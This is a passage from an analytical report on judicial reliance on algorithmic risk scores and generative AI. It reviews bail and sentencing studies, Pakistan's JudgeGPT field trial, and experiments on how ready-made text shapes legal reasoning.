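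According to Greiner and colleagues, Commissioner Jason Hanson conducted the "overwhelming majority" of hearings. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing in May 2018 at which another commissioner, Brian Asmus, decided bail for a man who had missed court once before. Asmus considered it a "close call" and followed the recommendation of a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues are therefore slightly inaccurate when they write that "the same human judge" decided the cases in both groups, as is *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025), which states that only one judge took part. Still, one person decided most of the trial's many cases, so its standard errors do not measure how differently other judges might respond.

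To find out whether the score improved decisions, the researchers had to count two types of error: a signature bond for someone who then missed court or reoffended, and cash bail for someone who would have done neither. Nobody can observe unnecessary bail directly, because nobody knows how a person who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation gets around the problem. Let *p* be the share of defendants who would miss court or reoffend if they all received signature bonds. Then:

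Unnecessary bail = share given cash bail − (*p* − share given a signature bond who missed court or reoffended)

Because assignment to the groups was random, *p* should be about the same in both. It cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's result from the other's, leaving only quantities they can count. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either type of error for missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes.

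In the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) analysed all 30 months and again found a modest shift in the commissioner's decisions towards the recommendations. The shift was larger for some defendants. Among those who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58% when he did not. Yet the overall rate of new crime was 28% with the printout and 27% without it. They think the most likely explanation is that the PSA did not distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk people in Dane County, and that the type of bail affected the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, the commissioner could have deferred much more without any visible effect on crime.

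Hanson himself thought the tool improved his decisions. He called it "the best tool I have" and told Greiner and colleagues that he would be "astonished" if it had no effect on missed hearings, new crime or time in jail. His experience is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which judges describe how generative AI helps them.

The trial may also understate the tool's influence. Hanson said that as he became familiar with the scores, he got better at guessing them in cases where he did not receive one. To the extent that he guessed correctly, the tool affected both groups of cases. Raji and Liu add that a judge who sees scores in only half of cases might disregard them to treat everyone consistently, and might respond more if every case had one. But their model also allows that a judge who sees more scores may see more mistakes and lose trust. They explored these possibilities with simulations,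 so how Hanson would have behaved with a score in every case remains unknown.

Much of Hanson's resistance seems to have been sensible. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that the county would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner did if it had applied every recommendation automatically. They got a similar result when they gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. The commissioner didn't see Llama 3's answers, so this is evidence about the model's accuracy, not about deference. Today's models are also far more capable than Llama 3.

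### Who benefited when judges overrode the score

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, where courts began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s. One aim was to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison. If a person scored below a cutoff, the judge received a recommendation to divert them to another punishment. People just below the cutoff should closely resemble people just above it, so a sharp difference in their sentences is probably due to the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

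The recommendations clearly influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received it. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, so total incarceration for nonviolent offenders barely changed. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The scores' influence also seemed to fade over time, which they take as a sign that judges did not find the scores useful. Reoffending was hard to predict, and even the researchers' own model explained less than 3% of the variation in it.

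Young defendants gained most clearly from judges' overrides. Youth strongly predicts reoffending, so it raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less blameworthy. Relative to older defendants, the use of scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and the length of their sentences by 12%. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increases would have been 15 points and 53% if judges had followed every recommendation. These overrides were not necessarily mistakes, since a judge can accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence would be unjust.

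Other overrides are harder to defend, because judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. Use of the scores had no detectable effect on racial disparities across the state, but disparities grew in the courts where the scores seemed to have most influence. In the version they published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict adherence to the scores would have reduced incarceration but led to longer sentences for young people.

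In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined whether judges improve on an algorithm's predictions when they override it in bail decisions. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. In their study, the remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

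Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount that the researchers then looked for what the better judges had noticed by collecting case-report details that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness, out-of-state addresses and aggravating circumstances. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The other judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses did little to predict misconduct. About six of the 62 judges in the sample were in the better group, so these patterns are only clues to good judgment.

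In a 2019 meta-analysis reported by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Jodi Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies of risk assessment. Using risk tools was associated with less incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and less reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). At those ratios, an incarceration rate of 40% would fall to about 30%, and a reoffending rate of 30% would fall to about 27%. Those would be worthwhile gains, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of evidence as low.

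A simple comparison of the years before and after Dane County adopted the PSA would have given a biased estimate of the PSA's effect, because the county made other reforms around the same time. It cut the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48, introduced text-message reminders of court dates and stopped requiring every defendant to take drug tests.

### Did judges rely on the scores too much?

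Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this literature that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance", and that this should ease fears that the technology causes automation bias. Much of what they review supports them. Hanson set cash bail in only about half the cases where he saw it recommended. Virginia's judges rejected most diversion recommendations, and the scores' influence there declined. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, under-reliance was the bigger problem, since most judges would have made better predictions by overriding the algorithm less often.

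But judges who often override recommendations may still rely on them too much. A judge might reject 30% of recommendations and still follow many of the wrong ones. The Dane County trial comes closest to testing this because it measured errors, and it found no significant increase. That result is an average, though, so the score may have improved some decisions and worsened others.

Two studies not included in their review also complicate the evidence. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an account of Albright's research in Kentucky, explains that decisions changed even though the underlying risk predictions did not. Albright suggests that a recommendation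 reduces the consequences of a mistake for the judge, who can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, also found that judges responded to incentives. Just before an election, judges seeking another term were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

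The two studies show that judges can defer for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice, but they do not prove over-reliance, since a judge who follows a recommendation for self-protection may still make the right decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are right that judges have not treated risk scores as orders, but they are more reassuring about automation bias than the evidence supports, because it comes from a few tools used almost entirely in the United States.

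### Why generated text may be different

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi excluded document generation from their review, and their conclusion may not apply to it. A risk score addresses one question, and the judge can see where it enters the decision. Hanson was sceptical of the flag for violent crime and of the formula behind the recommendation, so he gave them less attention and concentrated on the other two scores and the criminal history behind them. An AI-generated draft order supplies the facts, the authorities and the reasons that connect them. A judge who distrusts one paragraph cannot set it aside so easily, because the conclusion may depend on it and the draft may omit facts that would support a different conclusion.

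Rejecting an AI draft also takes more work than rejecting a risk score. Ordering a signature bond is no harder than ordering cash bail, so the commissioner saved no effort by following the PSA. A judge who rejects a 20-page draft has to write another or ask a clerk to do it. If people defer partly to save effort, we would expect judges to defer more to drafts than to scores.

The parties could also challenge the scores. In Dane County, the prosecutor and the public defender got their own copies of the printout, though often only minutes before the hearing, and Hanson sometimes asked them why they disagreed with it. By contrast, nobody outside chambers normally sees an AI draft. The losing party can appeal the final order but may never learn which parts of it AI wrote.

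Deference to a generated draft is harder for researchers to measure than deference to a risk score. They could measure deference in Dane County because the recommendation and the decision were both choices between two types of bond, and because half of the cases had no printout. When a judge edits a generated draft, there is no record of what the judge would have written without it. Saved versions would show which sentences the judge changed, but not which arguments the judge would have thought of independently. Researchers also have no outcome, such as a missed court date, to check the result against. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose to study risk scores partly because the legal correctness of an opinion is much harder to measure.

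Judges may keep overriding algorithmic advice because a new technology does not change their motives. Stevenson and Doleac argue that judges will ignore a tool, or use it strategically, when it conflicts with their own priorities. A Virginia judge who refused to imprison a 19-year-old on the basis of a risk score would probably also refuse to sign a well-written draft that reached the same result. Judges have long revised clerks' drafts, and a draft gives them more to object to than a number does. The decline in Virginia also suggests that early enthusiasm for a generative tool might not last.

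This argument is more convincing for outcomes than for reasoning. The overrides in these studies were all decisions about what should happen to a defendant, the part of a case where judges are most likely to have their own view. A judge could readily reverse a draft's conclusion and still accept its summary of the testimony or its choice of precedents. A habit of overriding is also not much protection by itself, since most of the bail judges' overrides were no better than random. Finding out how judges respond to generated text requires an experiment that gives a generative tool to some judges and not to others, and researchers have now run one in Pakistan.

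## The trial of an AI assistant among Pakistan's judges

Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its courts had 2.26 million cases pending in 2024. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe building an AI assistant called JudgeGPT for the country's trial courts and testing it with 1,559 judges from 118 courts, about half of Pakistan's trial judges. The researchers, who worked with the Federal Judicial Academy, call their trial the first large-scale field experiment with generative AI in a national justice system.

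They found that districts with more trained users resolved more cases, with no sign of more appeals or worse judgments. But a judge can resolve more cases by working more efficiently or by checking less, so the results need closer examination before we can draw conclusions about deference.

### From question to answer

One judge in the trial asked JudgeGPT whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family suit. The system handles a question like this in five steps:

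1. JudgeGPT derives search terms from the judge's question.
2. A search engine looks for those terms in 129,235 documents, made up of 128,292 court opinions from 1900 to 2024 and 943 statutes. The researchers had already divided these into overlapping passages of about 1,000 tokens.
3. The search engine ranks the passages by how well their words match the search terms, and JudgeGPT adds the top ten to the judge's question.
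4. Hidden instructions define the model's role as assistant to a Pakistani judge and tell it to cite only cases that it has been given.
5. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family writes the answer, with footnotes that open the source passages.

JudgeGPT searches by keyword, whereas many retrieval systems compare meanings. If the leading decision uses different words from JudgeGPT's search terms, it may not reach the top ten results, and the judge will see a well-sourced answer that omits it. The model can also draw on its training in addition to the passages.

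Sultan Mehmood told IEEE Spectrum that some judges were already using commercial chatbots, which often invented Pakistani cases. The article, which Telkom University reposted as *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), notes that the researchers do not report how often JudgeGPT hallucinates.

### Who received the tool and the training

| Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course | Training began |
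|---|---|---|---|
| 487 | Yes | Targeted | March 2024 |
| 492 | Yes | Targeted | September 2024 |
| 218 | Yes | Targeted | February 2025 |
| 180 | Yes | General | February 2025 |
| 182 | No | General | February 2025 |

In total, 1,197 judges received the tool with targeted training. The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom, five home assignments that required AI, and a final project. In the lectures, Elliott Ash, one of the researchers, explained how language models work, showed examples of helpful and faulty answers, and told judges to verify output against authoritative legal sources. Pakistan's Supreme Court gave similar advice in the ruling covered by Daily Times' *SC recommends AI guidelines for judiciary in landmark verdict* (2025). During the course, judges practised research, summarising and drafting while checking citations and reading the sources behind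 them.

The course also ranked tasks by risk. It recommended improving text and summarising documents as valuable, low-risk uses. It warned against asking general legal questions not tied to a particular law or precedent, because the model is especially likely to hallucinate when answering them.

The general course covered technology and law, including research tools, machine learning and AI bias, but gave no instruction on JudgeGPT. The control group, 182 judges without access to the tool, also took this course, so they had heard about some of AI's weaknesses.

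The trial had three arms: the tool with targeted training, the tool with general training, and general training only. *Courts of Tomorrow Experimental Design* (2024), a planning document for the trial, shows that the first 979 judges to register all received the tool and targeted training, and that chance decided only whether they started in the first or second round. The researchers randomised only the 580 later registrants across the three arms. Mehmood and colleagues, however, describe all 1,559 judges as randomised across the three arms.

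Comparing all 1,197 judges with the control group therefore mixes the effect of the tool with any differences between early and late registrants. The judges who trained first had rated their confidence in legal research at 6.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.2 for the control group, and they used online legal resources more.

Mehmood and colleagues reply that the groups were similar on most of the characteristics they tested and that the results are broadly similar whichever group of trained judges they use. But the estimates are noticeably smaller for the 218 judges whom they randomised directly against the control group. In a follow-up survey, the share of these judges who said they often used generative AI was 7.7 percentage points higher than in the control group (standard error 6.7), compared with 20.8 points higher (standard error 5.2) for the judges who trained first. The comparison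 using the directly randomised judges is fairer, but its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect.

### How much judges used JudgeGPT

Mehmood and colleagues report that targeted training increased use of the AI assistant about fourfold compared with general training. Forty weeks after receiving access, judges with targeted training had sent an average of more than 200 prompts each, while those with general training had sent fewer than 50. The gap in logins was smaller, at nearly 60 compared with about 20.

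The gap is larger over the whole study period, with about 212 prompts per judge (standard error 13) after targeted training and 25 (standard error 9) after general training. But most of the judges with targeted training had access for longer, so the 40-week comparison is better.

Some of this use was coursework. The trial's registration, Ash and Mehmood's *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), explains that the chat logs include prompts from lectures and homework, and only the targeted course set homework that required AI. Use also dropped after each of the first two courses started, from 28,703 prompts in March 2024 to 13,506 in April, and from 35,473 in September to 22,637 in October. The difference between the groups is too large and lasted too long for homework to explain all of it, but that difference overstates how much the training changed judges' ordinary work.

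Trained judges kept using the tool over the first 40 weeks, as the researchers emphasise, but use declined over the longer term. The number of people logging in each month peaked at 692 in March 2025 and had fallen to 234, or 15% of registered accounts, by May 2026. Those who remained were also sending fewer prompts, about 14 a month compared with 38. Some judges may have lost interest in AI and others may have moved to newer chatbots, but the figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

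Before the trial, only about a quarter of judges said they were familiar with language models, but in the follow-up survey 55% of the control group said they used generative AI for judicial work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares judges who had JudgeGPT with judges who had to rely on whatever other tools they could find, not with judges who didn't use AI.

### Did judges resolve more cases?

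Pakistan's published court statistics cover districts, not individual judges. To estimate the effect on cases resolved, Mehmood and colleagues compared districts according to the share of their judges who belonged to the group trained in March 2024. They used annual figures from 2021 to 2024, so the estimate covers roughly the first nine months of the trial. In their fullest model:

Additional cases resolved per year = 9,239 × share of judges trained

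In the median district, 20% of judges were in that group, which gives 0.20 × 9,239 = 1,848 additional cases, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,201 cases a year. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1,610 to 2,080 cases, or 5.5% to 7.1%.

This interval is narrow, but it relies on the assumption that districts with more trained judges would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest, which randomisation does not guarantee. Suppose two districts have 20 judges each. In one, 12 volunteer and six receive early training, while in the other, four volunteer and two receive it. The first district then has 30% of its judges trained and the second has 10%, only because more judges volunteered in the first. If districts with more volunteers were already improving faster, the estimated effect of JudgeGPT would include some of that improvement.

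The researchers could address this by comparing districts with similar shares of volunteers. The controls they list cover the number of judges and vacancies, but not the number of volunteers. This matters especially because 2024 was unusual. The number of cases that Pakistan's trial courts resolved rose from 3.3 million to almost 5 million, and the number of criminal cases rose by more than 80%. The model removes the part of this increase that all districts shared, but not any additional increase in districts that happened to have more volunteers.

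Mehmood and colleagues offer several checks in response:

- Districts with more trained judges did not differ significantly from the others beforehand in caseload, number of judges or vacancies.
- The estimated differences in earlier years were small, and a clear gap appeared only in 2024.
- When the researchers randomly reshuffled the treatment 1,000 times, the real estimate was far larger than most of the results.
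- The estimate stayed positive whichever region they left out.

These checks make it less likely that the result is due to chance or a long-standing trend. They do not rule out that something else that changed in 2024 in the districts with the most volunteers could have caused it.

Another reason for caution is the large effect that the estimate implies for each trained judge. David Autor, an economist at MIT, told IEEE Spectrum that the 6.3% increase was credible. That figure sounds modest because it covers a whole district, and only a fifth of the judges in the median district had received the training. In their cost calculation, the researchers convert it into 38.5 additional cases a month for each trained judge, an increase of a third over the baseline of 115.

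Trained judges sent only about 22 prompts a month over their first 40 weeks. If the district estimate reflected only the effect of JudgeGPT, each prompt would have led to almost two additional resolved cases. One answer can help with several similar cases, and judges may have applied what they learned in the course to other AI tools, but the estimate still seems likely to include something besides the effect of JudgeGPT.

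The paper's summary statistics list a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, although a share cannot exceed 1, and the paper does not explain why. The error may be only in that table, but if the same values went into the main analysis, a few extreme districts could have had a large influence on the result. An alternative version that uses the logarithm of the number of trained judges instead of their share also gives a positive estimate, but with all the controls included it is significant only at the 10% level.

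The paper's estimate that JudgeGPT saves $38.50 for every dollar spent depends on the same figures. It assumes that eight judges with the tool can do the work of ten without it, and it leaves out the labour cost of building and maintaining the system. The researchers acknowledge that no court reduced its number of judges.

### Did the quality of decisions suffer?

Appeals provide an indirect test of whether judges were resolving cases carelessly, since losing parties might then appeal more often. Mehmood and colleagues counted appeals within the district courts, where a different judge hears the appeal. The average was 19.4 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. At median exposure to the training, the estimated change was a fall of 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.36 to a rise of 0.02.

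The fall is not reliable, because it is significant only at the 10% level and loses significance under the strictest correction for testing several outcomes at once. The evidence against a large increase is stronger. If parties had appealed the 1,848 additional cases at twice the usual rate, the overall rate would have risen by more than 1 per 1,000, well outside the interval.

But a stable appeal rate does not necessarily mean that decisions were equally good. The additional cases may have been simple ones that parties rarely appeal. Litigants may also fail to notice a missing precedent, or be unable to afford an appeal. High Court reviews, including reversals, will take years to appear in the data.

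The second test used about 4,000 judgments that judges had submitted through the courses, because Pakistan does not systematically digitise trial court judgments. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini compared judgments that the same judge had written before and after the intervention, and assessed which was better in clarity, presentation of facts and legal reasoning. It rated the later judgment higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. The estimated effect is 16.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.8.

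This is weak evidence of improvement. The analysis covers only 259 judges, and the effect was not statistically significant in a test designed for this kind of estimate (p = 0.19). If the control group's judgments had not changed in quality, the model should have picked the later one as better about half the time. It picked the later one less often than that, which accounts for nearly half of the gap between the groups, and nobody has explained why the control group's later judgments scored worse.

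The judges chose which judgments to submit, which might also have affected the result. In the registration, Ash and Mehmood planned to use random samples of judgments from the Academy. Judges selecting judgments for a course may choose the best ones, and those who have just completed a course on AI may choose ones that show what they learned.

To check the model's assessments, two experienced Pakistani lawyers each compared 90 pairs of judgments without knowing which came first. Excluding ties, they agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%). When both lawyers preferred the same judgment, the model's assessment matched theirs 75.9% of the time.

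However, agreement on average does not rule out a systematic preference for AI-generated prose. AI-detection software classified 15% of the text in the control group's judgments as AI-generated, and the estimated share was 8.5 percentage points higher for judges with targeted training. If GPT-5-mini rates the polished text that language models produce more favorably, judges might get better ratings for using one. A breakdown of the lawyers' own preferences by group would have helped check this, but the paper reports only their rates of agreement.

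The lawyers and the model also evaluated the judgments without the case files, so they could assess whether a judgment was clear and its reasoning coherent, but not whether it described the testimony accurately or omitted an inconvenient document. John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology, told IEEE Spectrum that it was not clear whether the quality of justice had improved. That seems right, since there is little evidence about whether the judgments were correct, although nothing indicates that they became worse to read.

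The researchers found no significant change in the length or readability of judgments, or in gender or religious bias, although the bias estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate effects. In their ethics appendix, they warn that access to AI without targeted training may reduce the quality of opinions. The trial does not support that warning, because the estimate for judges with general training was positive but far too uncertain to show an effect in either direction.

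### What judges asked for

The chat logs are the most distinctive part of the study, because researchers can rarely see what judges ask an AI tool. A language model classified the conversations of 805 judges by task:

| Task | Average share of a judge's conversations |
|---|---|
| Answering general legal questions | 39.7% |
| Improving text the judge had written | 16.7% |
| Generating new text | 15.2% |
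| Finding cases or statutes | 11.8% |
| Helping to decide a case | 7.8% |
| Summarising or answering questions about a supplied document | 4.2% |
| Personal and other uses | 2.0% |
| Criticising arguments or reasoning | 1.5% |
| Translating | 1.1% |

The most common use was thus the one the targeted course warned against. In their conclusion, Mehmood and colleagues describe clarifying legal concepts as a relatively safe form of support that leaves the decision to the judge. But even when the judge decides, a wrong explanation of the law can determine the outcome as surely as a direct recommendation. An explanation is also harder to check than an edited paragraph, since the judge may not know which case or statute to check it against.

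Judges who took the targeted course devoted a larger share of their AI use to improving text and summarising documents, and a smaller share to general legal questions, than judges who had only general training. This is good evidence that the course influenced what judges asked for. It is less certain that the course made their use of AI safer, because errors in summaries easily go unnoticed.

The researchers also classified each conversation by the role the judge gave the tool. On average, judges sought information in 54.8% of their conversations. In 17.2%, they had already settled the substance and wanted the tool to write or edit the text. In 3.8%, they asked for feedback on their own work.

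A further 18.1% involved what the paper calls "substantive AI delegation", in which judges asked the tool to choose an outcome, supply the reasoning or write an opinion with little guidance beyond the facts. One judge asked whether a man accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail. Another described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Brazil's national resolution forbids judges from asking generative AI this sort of question.

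Such requests made up 12.5% of the median judge's conversations, so they were not confined to a few enthusiasts. In the American survey, very few federal judges reported using AI to help decide cases, but the survey relied on what judges were willing to disclose. The Pakistani logs record what judges typed, in a different legal system and with a tool that their own academy had given them.

The language model made these classifications from the judges' prompts alone, without JudgeGPT's answers, and had to choose a single main purpose for each conversation. A judge who had already decided to grant bail but did not mention it would appear to be delegating the decision, while one who asked a general question and then adopted the entire answer would appear only to be seeking information. The paper does not report any check of the labels by human readers.

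According to Telkom University's repost, training reduced the share of inappropriate delegation. In the text of their paper, Mehmood and colleagues make the more limited claim that training encouraged judges to decide first and then ask the tool to carry out the decision. Even if the share did fall, the number of inappropriate requests may have risen, because judges with targeted training used JudgeGPT much more. If they sent four times as many prompts, the share would have to fall by three-quarters to keep the number the same.

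### What the trial reveals about deference

Unlike the experiments with doctors, the trial did not plant wrong answers. It also did not ask judges for a provisional view before they consulted the tool. We therefore cannot calculate how often judges accepted bad answers or how much good ones improved their decisions.

Planting errors in live cases could have harmed litigants, and asking overworked judges to record a view in every case would have been impractical. The researchers could have done both more safely in the home assignments. They could have given judges closed or fictitious cases, inserted errors into some of the AI's answers and counted how many judges noticed. Comparing judges before and after the lectures on verification would also have shown whether the training made them better at catching mistakes.

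The chat logs could provide more evidence without a new experiment. In the registration, Ash and Mehmood proposed comparing the text of rulings with the chatbot's answers to each judge, to see when and how judges used them. The published analysis does not include this comparison, which would show how much of an AI draft ended up in the judgment. Because a judge might keep a passage after checking it carefully, records of how often judges opened the footnotes would help distinguish careful use from copying, but the paper does not report any.

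Mehmood and colleagues used the survey to check whether trained judges had resolved more cases by working longer. They found no significant change in the hours that judges reported spending on research or administration, or in reported workload. They take this as evidence of greater productivity. But if judges did resolve a third more cases in the same number of hours, they spent about a quarter less time on each one. Some of that saving could have come from faster searching and typing, and some from less reading and thought.

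One participating judge, who spoke to IEEE Spectrum anonymously, said that research that used to take hours now takes one prompt. When a precedent runs to ten pages, the judge asks JudgeGPT for a summary instead of reading it all. This may be a sensible use of limited time for a judge whose assigned caseload has not fallen below 1,000 in more than a decade. It is also deference as this report uses the term, and the trial does not show how often it led to a mistake.

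The results may also not apply to judges elsewhere. Participants volunteered for evening classes, received certificates for completing them and could win a trip to a symposium in Zurich if they ranked in the top 1% for engagement. Judges with no interest in AI might use such a tool less, or less carefully.

JudgeGPT ran on GPT-4-family models, which are now several generations old. Ash told IEEE Spectrum that the team has since updated both the model and the database. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, so judges would have less reason to open the footnotes.

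## How ready-made text shapes legal reasoning

The published results of the Pakistani trial do not trace AI text into judgments, so the closest randomised evidence on how ready-made text affects judicial writing comes from Wikipedia and predates chatbots. Further evidence comes from tests on law students and lawyers, and from two opinions in which an American judge published his questions to chatbots and their answers.

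### What the judge no longer sees

A summary leaves out some of the evidence, and its wording can affect how readers interpret the rest. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a commercial AI tool's one-sentence summary of a complaint. The summary begins "Defendant discriminated against Plaintiff on the basis of his race". A complaint contains only the plaintiff's accusations, but the summary reads like a court's finding.

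An AI tool's answer to a research question can narrow the issues a judge considers. Suppose a clerk asks the tool what counts as a "material breach" of contract. The answer may be accurate and well sourced, but the case may depend on whether the other side waived its right to complain. If the clerk's memo covers only material breach, the judge has to think of waiver unprompted.

A full draft also supplies a conclusion, and a judge who doubts it must argue against it. The draft will probably answer the losing side's arguments, but it may state them more weakly than the brief did.

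Clerks' memos and drafts have always had these effects. But a clerk has usually read the file, and the judge can ask what the clerk left out and why. If the judge asks a language model the same thing, it will generate a plausible explanation whether or not that explanation is true.

### Wikipedia articles and Irish judgments

*User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether convenient text changes what judges write. The researchers chose Ireland partly because Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on Irish cases. Law students and academics wrote articles on 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions. The researchers paired decisions that came from the same year and area of law and had similar citation histories. They then published one randomly chosen article from each pair and withheld the other.

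Of the 77 published articles, 66 went online in May 2020 and the other 11 in 2019. The researchers tracked citations to all 154 decisions until the end of 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared.

| Court citing the decision | Effect of an article on monthly citations per decision | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All three courts | +0.122 | 0.074 |
| High Court | +0.129 | below 0.001 |
| Court of Appeal | −0.003 | 0.885 |
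| Supreme Court | −0.005 | 0.931 |

In the year before the articles were published, the average decision received 0.52 citations a month, so the overall increase was about 23%, though it was only marginally significant. In the High Court, where major cases begin, citations rose 66% from a baseline of 0.193 a month per decision, or about ten more a month across the 77 decisions. High Court citations to the decisions without a published article fell over the same period, probably because of the pandemic and the court calendar. Allowing for that fall, an article roughly doubled a decision's High Court citations.

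Because the researchers also had articles on the unpublished decisions, they could check whether judgments echoed the published ones. They turned each text into a list of word frequencies, gave less weight to common words, and measured how closely the lists matched on a scale from 0 to 1. When they left out the articles' quotations from the decisions, publication raised the similarity by 0.012 (standard error 0.006).

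That shift is small, and not every version of the test was significant. The method also measures shared vocabulary rather than copied sentences, so a judge who learned from Wikipedia that a decision was relevant to a particular point, and then read the decision, might use more of the article's words.

Thompson and colleagues had no access to the lawyers' filings, so they could not tell whether judges, their staff or the lawyers had used the articles. They suspect that judges or their staff did at least some of the time, mainly because publication increased citations that supported the judge's conclusion but not citations to decisions that the judge distinguished from the case at hand.

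This argument is weaker than it looks, because judges rarely cite decisions just to distinguish them. The average decision had 3 supporting citations and only 0.42 distinguishing ones. If publication had raised both by the same percentage, the increase in distinguishing citations would have been about a seventh of the increase in supporting ones, and the experiment could easily have failed to detect it. In any case, about 85% of the additional High Court citations were neutral ones that described the legal background.

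The researchers think workload explains why the effect appeared only in the High Court, which had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, compared with one for every 26 in the appeal courts. MIT News' *Study finds Wikipedia influences judicial behavior* adds that convenience matters more to judges and clerks with heavier workloads. Timing may also have contributed, because most of the articles had been online for less than eight months when tracking ended, and an appeal court starts from a judgment and authorities that may be older than that.

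The experiment did not test what happens when the text is wrong, or whether the text changed the outcome of any case. But the unpublished decisions were presumably just as relevant as the published ones, and High Court judges cited them less because there was no convenient account of them online. An AI research tool could have a similar effect on a much larger scale, since it selects a few precedents every time someone asks it a question.

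### Law students with AI summaries

In early 2022, Nielsen and colleagues had 206 students from nine American law schools each read three complaints and answer questions about them. The researchers randomly gave them no AI help, a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting, or both. The highlighting shaded the words that had most influenced the model's summary. All the students had the full text of the complaints, which people who rely on summaries often don't have.

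Highlighting alone cut the average time by about 30%, from just over 22 minutes to just under 16. The summary alone saved no time. Students who had both seemed slower than those with only highlighting, although that difference was marginally significant. Accuracy on factual questions ranged from 85.4% to 87.7%, and the researchers could rule out a gap of about 7 percentage points or more between the best and worst groups.

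The students also rated how strongly they agreed that the plaintiff should win. Neither form of help significantly changed those ratings, even though all three summaries presented the plaintiff's accusations as fact.

This is mildly reassuring, but the conditions were favourable. Two lawyers had assessed 100 of the tool's summaries, and the researchers used only summaries from the 58 that both considered fit to publish. The students had no deadline and could check every answer against the complaint. Thomson Reuters supplied the tool and employed two of the four researchers, under an agreement that guaranteed their academic freedom.

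Nielsen and colleagues also describe trials with large language models. Jonathan Choi and Daniel Schwarcz found that these models helped weaker students more than stronger ones on law exams, and may have hurt the strongest. In a later trial they ran with Amy Monahan, students using the models completed realistic drafting tasks faster, with little or no change in quality.

In 2025, Schwarcz and other colleagues reported a more encouraging trial that also looked at errors. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman cite it as evidence that students who used a retrieval-based tool worked faster and better than students without AI. They also note that hallucinated material turned up even in the work of students told not to use language models. Those students either ignored the instruction or made the errors themselves. A count of false citations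 in AI-assisted work therefore shows little about the AI's effect without a comparison group.

### When lawyers think AI wrote the text

A reader's opinion of a text can also depend on who they think wrote it. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024) asked 75 lawyers and law students to rate the correctness and language of legal documents, each labelled as written by either a person or AI. Participants clearly preferred the documents they believed a person had written.

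Harasta and colleagues worry that a judge who knows AI generated the arguments for a valid claim might find them less persuasive and reject the claim. Their participants only rated documents, so the study doesn't show that labeling a document as AI-generated would change a ruling.

The same bias could be useful inside chambers if it made judges read AI drafts more sceptically, but only when the judge knows that a draft came from AI. If a clerk hands over an AI draft without saying so, the judge will probably trust it as much as they trust the clerk.

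### What Judge Newsom asked the chatbots

Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, has described his own use of chatbots in unusual detail. In May 2024, his court decided *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. When he was sued over a child's injury, he wanted his insurer to defend him and cover any damages. The parties argued over whether his work was "landscaping", a word the policy did not define (Eleventh Circuit, 2024).

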